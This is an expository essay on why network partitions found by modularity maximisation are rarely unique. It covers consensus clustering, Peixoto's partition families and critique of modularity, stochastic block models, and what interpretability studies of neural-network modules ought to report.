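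Even a unique circuit for every behaviour wouldn't guarantee a unique partition. Suppose one behaviour needs exactly neurons 1, 2 and 3, and another needs exactly 3, 4 and 5. If neuron 3 is grouped with 1 and 2, that group is necessary and sufficient for the first behaviour, but neurons 4 and 5 are not sufficient for the second. If neuron 3 is grouped with 4 and 5 instead, that group is necessary and sufficient for the second behaviour, but neurons 1 and 2 are not sufficient for the first. A single group of all five is necessary and sufficient for both behaviours, but ablating it destroys both, so it can't provide a double dissociation. A researcher who knew all the causal facts would still have no reason to prefer either way of assigning neuron 3.

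Redundancy lets more partitions pass the tests. The "an" group remains sufficient if any one of its six neurons moves to another group. The remaining five are probably still necessary as a group if the neuron that moves is one of the five weaker ones. If so, at least six versions of the group pass, the original and the five that each lack one weaker neuron. Ten groups with this much redundancy would give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, passing partitions, provided the moved neurons don't cause the groups they join to fail.

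A partition has to work for many behaviours at once, and each behaviour can rule out some alternatives. This may be why the networks that learned several logic gates had fewer explanations. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, no community explains any layer for nearly 90% of the held-out prompts, so the tests place few constraints on much of the network.

Researchers could adapt the transfer test to partitions. They would match up the groups in two partitions with nearly equal scores, then ablate the two groups in each match separately on the same prompts. If the effects were the same, the disagreement about membership would hardly matter for those behaviours. If the effects differed, they could prefer the partition whose groups had more specific effects. None of the studies above compared near-tied partitions in this way.

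## Combining many partitions into one report

When many partitions score almost equally well, an analyst can report what they share and where they differ instead of picking one. Some groups of units may stay together in nearly every high-scoring partition, and these groups are a safer result than the single highest-scoring partition.

### From many partitions to stable groups

The procedure has four steps:

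1. Collect many high-scoring partitions of the same graph, using more than one search algorithm and many random starts.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of partitions, for example by variation of information.
3. Build the co-assignment matrix, whose entry $c_{ij}$ is the fraction of partitions that put units $i$ and $j$ in the same group.
4. Extract the groups whose members stay together, by linking every pair of units whose $c_{ij}$ exceeds a threshold.

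One algorithm isn't enough, because reruns of Louvain can agree with one another and still miss much of the range of partitions. More runs reduce sampling error but don't add partitions that the algorithm never finds. If $S$ partitions are independent draws, the standard error of $c$, the fraction of partitions in which two units share a group, is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/S}$. For two units that share a group 28% of the time, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 partitions and 1.4 with 1,000.

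The threshold needs to be high because co-assignment doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. If a and b share a group in 60% of the partitions, and so do b and c, then a and c may share one in only 20%. A threshold of 50% would still link all three. In general,

$$c_{ac} \ge c_{ab} + c_{bc} - 1$$

so with the 90% threshold that Rubinov and Sporns used for brain regions, two units with a common partner are together at least 80% of the time.

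The full matrix is impractical for large graphs. For the 295,000 GPT-2 features that Balcells and colleagues grouped, it would have about 43 billion entries. An analyst could instead calculate frequencies for only the pairs that share an edge.

### The ring of cliques again

The ring of 24 five-node cliques has 103,682 partitions in which each clique is either a module by itself or paired with a neighbour, and all of them have nearly the same modularity. A combined report could give them all equal weight.

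Cliques 1 and 2 share a group in 28,657 of the 103,682 partitions, or 27.6%. When they are paired, the other 22 cliques form a string. The last clique in a string is either single or paired with the one before it, so the number of ways to group a string is the sum of the counts for strings one and two cliques shorter. For 22 cliques, this gives 28,657.

| Pair of nodes | Number of pairs | Share of partitions that group them |
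|---|---|---|
| Same clique | 240 | 100% |
| Neighbouring cliques | 600 | 27.6% |
| Cliques further apart | 6,300 | 0% |

Any threshold between 27.6% and 100% returns the 24 cliques. The cliques are completely stable, although no single partition stands out. The partition that puts each clique in its own group has the lowest score of the 103,682, so an analyst who looked only for the highest score would not report it.

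Two of these partitions chosen at random are 0.80 bits apart on average, but a random one is only 0.55 bits from the partition with one clique per group, so that partition lies near the middle of the set.

The 27.6% depends on which partitions the analyst counts. If the analyst includes only the two best, neighbouring cliques are together half the time. The 100% for clique-mates is the same either way. A useful report would therefore give the cliques as the firm result and add that neighbouring cliques can merge with almost no loss of modularity.

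### Consensus clustering

Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, used the co-assignment matrix to produce one partition. They treat the matrix as a new weighted graph, delete the entries below a threshold, and run the same clustering algorithm repeatedly on what is left. If the runs all give the same partition, they stop. Otherwise they build a new matrix from the resulting partitions and repeat the process, though one round was usually enough.

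They tested the method on artificial graphs of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with built-in groups, combining 150 partitions each time. The consensus was closer to the built-in groups than the individual partitions were, and about 50 partitions were enough for a stable result. On a worm's neural network, repeated consensus partitions agreed with one another better than repeated best-of-many partitions did for five of the six algorithms they tried.

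A consensus partition usually doesn't score higher than its inputs, and Lancichinetti and Fortunato say a higher score isn't the aim. To explain why the method works, they use the example of randomly connected cliques. Modularity merges the cliques, but it can merge them in many ways, so any particular pair of cliques is together in only a small fraction of the partitions. The threshold removes those weak links and leaves the cliques separate. The near-ties that make each partition unreliable therefore also allow the consensus to undo the mergers.

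The result depends on the threshold. On the artificial graphs, low values worked best for Louvain, whereas simulated annealing needed values between 0.5 and 0.7. On the ring, a threshold below 0.276 would make the result worse, because 25 links of weight 0.276 would join each pair of neighbouring cliques instead of the original single edge. The highest-modularity partition of this new graph groups the cliques in threes, with a modularity of 0.739 compared with 0.550 for separate cliques.

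Consensus also can't remove an error that all the partitions share. Cutting one connecting edge of the ring leaves a string of cliques, and there is only one way to pair them all. That pairing has the highest modularity. A search that always found it would put the same cliques together 100% of the time, and no threshold would separate them.

Nor does a stable consensus show how much the original partitions agreed, as *Community membership consistency applied to corporate board interlock networks* (2020) points out. It suggests scoring each pair of nodes by

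$$s_{ij} = 2\,|c_{ij} - 0.5|$$

which is 1 if the partitions all agree about the pair and 0 if they split evenly. For neighbouring cliques on the ring, the score is 0.45. The average over all pairs of nodes is 0.95, because most pairs are in distant cliques that no partition would group. An average over every pair can therefore look reassuring even when the boundaries between modules are uncertain.

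### When the partitions form several families

Consensus clustering assumes that one set of groups can represent the whole sample. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) notes that this may be false and that some nodes may have no clear consensus group.

Suppose half of the partitions group subgroup a with b and c with d, and the other half group a with c and b with d. Each of these four pairs has a co-assignment of 50%. With a threshold above 50%, the consensus has four separate groups, a division that appears in none of the partitions. The matrix also doesn't show that a is grouped with b exactly when c is grouped with d. A better summary would list both partitions, each with its 50% share of the sample.

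Peixoto (2021), in *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions*, showed that a consensus partition can fail to show whether the partitions behind it have anything in common. Peixoto repeatedly assigned 100 nodes to four groups at random, so the partitions had no structure in common. A consensus based on variation of information put every node in one group. A second method, which maximises the number of nodes that match, returned four groups that looked like any other random partition. A third produced more and more groups as the number of partitions grew.

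Peixoto's alternative method sorts the partitions into families. Group labels are arbitrary, so the method first matches labels across partitions to make the partitions overlap as much as possible. It then describes each family by the probability that each node has each label. The search moves partitions between families, merges families or splits them, and keeps a change only if it makes the description more probable given the sample. This search also determines the number of families, so the analyst doesn't have to set it.

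Peixoto found 11 families among 100,000 partitions of a network of books about politics, where an edge means that customers often bought the two books together. The largest family held only about 23% of the partitions. The single most probable partition divided the books into liberal, neutral and conservative, but it belonged to the third-largest family, which held 13%. The two larger families split either the liberal or the neutral books further. The method that maximises matching nodes combined pieces of different families into a very improbable partition.

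Kirkley and Newman (2021), in *Representative community divisions of networks*, choose a few of the sampled partitions to represent the rest. They imagine sending the whole sample as a message that gives the representatives in full and describes every other partition by how it differs from the closest representative. The best representatives minimize the length of this message plus a penalty for each representative.

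They don't believe that a network normally has one correct number of representatives. A peak in the score can be so broad that it covers very different partitions, or so narrow that neighbouring peaks differ only in trivial details. The analyst therefore sets the penalty according to how much detail is useful. This is sensible, but it means that a statement such as "the network has three alternative decompositions" depends partly on the penalty the analyst chose.

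Bhandari and colleagues combined the partitions from 100 Louvain runs into one. Grouping those partitions by similarity would have shown whether the combined partition was a fair summary.

### Peixoto's case against modularity

All of these methods summarise the partitions they are given, so if the groups in those partitions are spurious, the summary will be too. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* (Peixoto, 2021) argues that this is a serious risk with modularity, and that researchers should not use it to draw conclusions about how a network is organised.

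Maximising modularity finds groups even in random graphs. Peixoto generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes in which every node had five edges. Maximising modularity on one of them gave 15 groups that looked clear when plotted. Peixoto calls this "data dredging", or searching until a pattern turns up.

The method also misses real groups. In a network that Peixoto built with 30 groups, it found only 18, because the resolution limit merged several pairs.

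Peixoto then maximised modularity on 263 real networks and on randomised versions that kept every node's degree. The number of groups in a real network was strongly correlated with the number in its randomised version. We may therefore learn little about a network's organisation from the number of groups. Similarly, Lange et al. found about as many groups in untrained neural networks as in trained ones.

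Filan and colleagues compared the best score with the scores of shuffled networks, which answers only part of this criticism. One dense cluster in an otherwise random graph could lift the best score above chance even if the remaining groups were noise. Consensus doesn't solve the problem either, because different searches of a random graph all use the same edges and can agree on groups that exist only by chance.

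Peixoto calls the use of modularity in recent work a "red flag", but makes an exception for studies that have secondary evidence for their groups. Successful ablation tests would presumably count as such evidence. Modularity would then only suggest candidate groups, and a spurious group would do little harm because it should fail the test.

### Stochastic block models

Peixoto recommends stochastic block models instead. A stochastic block model is a recipe for generating random graphs that have groups. It assigns every node to a group, then adds each possible edge with a probability that depends only on which groups the two nodes belong to. To find the groups in a real graph, a researcher runs the recipe backwards. If $A$ is the observed graph and $b$ a partition, Bayes' rule gives

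$$P(b \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid b)\,P(b)}{P(A)}$$

so every partition receives a probability, and adding groups raises that probability only if the edges justify them.

The two joined triangles show how this works. Suppose that every partition is equally likely in advance, and that each edge probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If $e$ of the $n$ possible edges within a group, or between two groups, are present, they contribute a factor of

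$$\frac{e!\,(n-e)!}{(n+1)!}$$

to $P(A \mid b)$. With one group per triangle, each triangle has all three of its possible edges and contributes 1/4. One of the nine possible edges between the triangles is present, which contributes 1/90. The product is 1/1,440. With all six nodes in one group, 7 of 15 possible edges are present, which gives 1/102,960. Two groups are therefore 71.5 times as probable as one. A difference between two values of Q has no such interpretation.

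A group in a block model is a set of nodes that connect to the rest of the graph in the same way, whether or not they connect to one another. This helps with layered graphs, where units in the same layer have no edges between them, but it also changes what a module is. Two neurons that receive the same inputs and feed the same outputs could share a group, even if the researcher was looking for a chain of neurons that work in sequence.

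The probabilities also depend on the model's assumption that edges are independent of one another once the groups are known. A graph of similarities between neurons violates this assumption, because near-copies of the same neuron must also resemble one another. A block model that treated each of those edges as independent evidence would overstate the probability of its groups.

### Near-ties in block models

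Block models can also have near-ties. In the two-triangle graph, putting corner c in its own group gives 1/2,016, so this partition is 71% as probable as the split into triangles. Isolating corner d instead is equally probable, and together these two partitions are more probable than the best one. Under modularity, each scored 0.194, far below the best partition's 0.357.

Six nodes provide very little evidence, so some uncertainty is appropriate here. In a large graph that follows the model and has detectable groups, the probability should concentrate on one partition, but in real networks it often doesn't. Good and colleagues warn that likelihood scores can also be extremely degenerate, and Peixoto's 11 families of book partitions came from a block model.

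A social network of 34 karate club members is a harder case. The club later split into two factions, which researchers often treat as the correct groups. Peixoto found 30 families of partitions. The most plausible one put all 34 members in a single group, and the split into factions ranked ninth. A different version of the block model gave nine families, and the leading one was close to the factions. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of similarity measure did for Lange et al.

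Block models are therefore useful because they give each alternative a weight, even when they don't give a unique answer. Several competing families of partitions can be a sign that the model fits badly. A single family isn't proof of a good fit, though, since a model that is too simple can also produce just one. Peixoto also compares versions of the model by the total evidence for each.

Sampling is a problem for both approaches. Good and colleagues say that anyone who combines partitions needs an unbiased and fairly complete sample, which may be infeasible to get when there are exponentially many partitions. They suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that, if it runs long enough, visits each partition in proportion to its assigned probability. How often Louvain returns a partition does not measure this probability. The random search can get stuck, especially if it moves only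 one node at a time. Peixoto used a version that merges and splits whole groups to reduce this problem.

Many researchers still use modularity, and it is central to *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* by Pozo Montaño and Taboh (2026). They say an influential 2016 review presents limitations such as degeneracy as intrinsic to the search for groups. If that is right, near-ties require care with every method and are not by themselves a reason to abandon modularity. This does not answer Peixoto's other objection, that modularity finds groups in noise, because a method can do so even when it has a clear best partition.

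### Why no algorithm is best for every network

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, proved that edges alone can't determine the correct groups, because different processes, each with its own true groups, can generate the same network. The two joined triangles might come from a process that makes edges within each triangle more likely, or from one that places edges without regard to groups and produced those seven by chance. Fitting a block model can show which process is more probable under the model's assumptions, but it can't rule the other out.

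The karate club is another example. Under a basic block model, Peel and colleagues found two separate peaks among the partitions into two groups. The partition at the higher peak separates leaders from followers, and the one at the lower peak matches the factions. When the model allows for differences in degree, the best partition is closer to the factions. Both divisions describe the club reasonably, and a researcher who knew only who the club's officers were might have taken the division into leaders and followers as correct.

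They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Every algorithm is equally accurate when averaged over all possible combinations of a network and a correct partition, so an algorithm that does better on some cases must do worse on others.

The theorem doesn't mean that modularity and block models are equally good for neural networks. The average includes every combination, even those in which the correct groups are unrelated to the edges, which an algorithm could solve only by luck. Peel and colleagues say that one method may well be better within a restricted class of networks. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared 16 methods for this reason, and Peixoto cites its results on 572 networks as evidence that modularity systematically finds too much structure.

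Interpretability researchers can also go beyond a network's edges by ablating a group and measuring what changes, an experiment that isn't possible on a social network like the karate club. The theorems therefore limit what clustering can establish alone, but they don't settle how much it can establish when combined with causal tests.

### What a study of modules should publish

A reader can judge whether a reported set of modules is unique only if the study gives enough information about the alternatives. It should publish:

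- The graph itself, with the definition of the units, the edge weights and any cutoff for weak edges. Other researchers can then search for rival partitions.
- The search algorithms, the number of runs of each and the scores they reached. If all the runs used one algorithm, their agreement may reflect that algorithm's bias.
- Every distinct partition within a stated margin of the best score, such as 1%, and the distances between them. This shows whether the rivals differ in a few units or in the largest modules.
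- The co-assignment frequencies within each reported module, including the lowest. An average over all pairs of units can hide an uncertain boundary.
- The number of families among the partitions and the share of partitions in each. A single consensus can mix incompatible alternatives.
- The same analysis of randomised graphs, including how stable their groups are. Groups that exist only by chance can be stable too.
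- Results for another resolution, another kind of edge weight and, if the units are learned features, a newly trained set of features. Rerunning the search on one graph can't reveal how much these choices matter.
- Ablation results for the closest rival partitions as well as the reported one. If the rival modules pass the same tests, passing is not evidence that the reported modules are unique.
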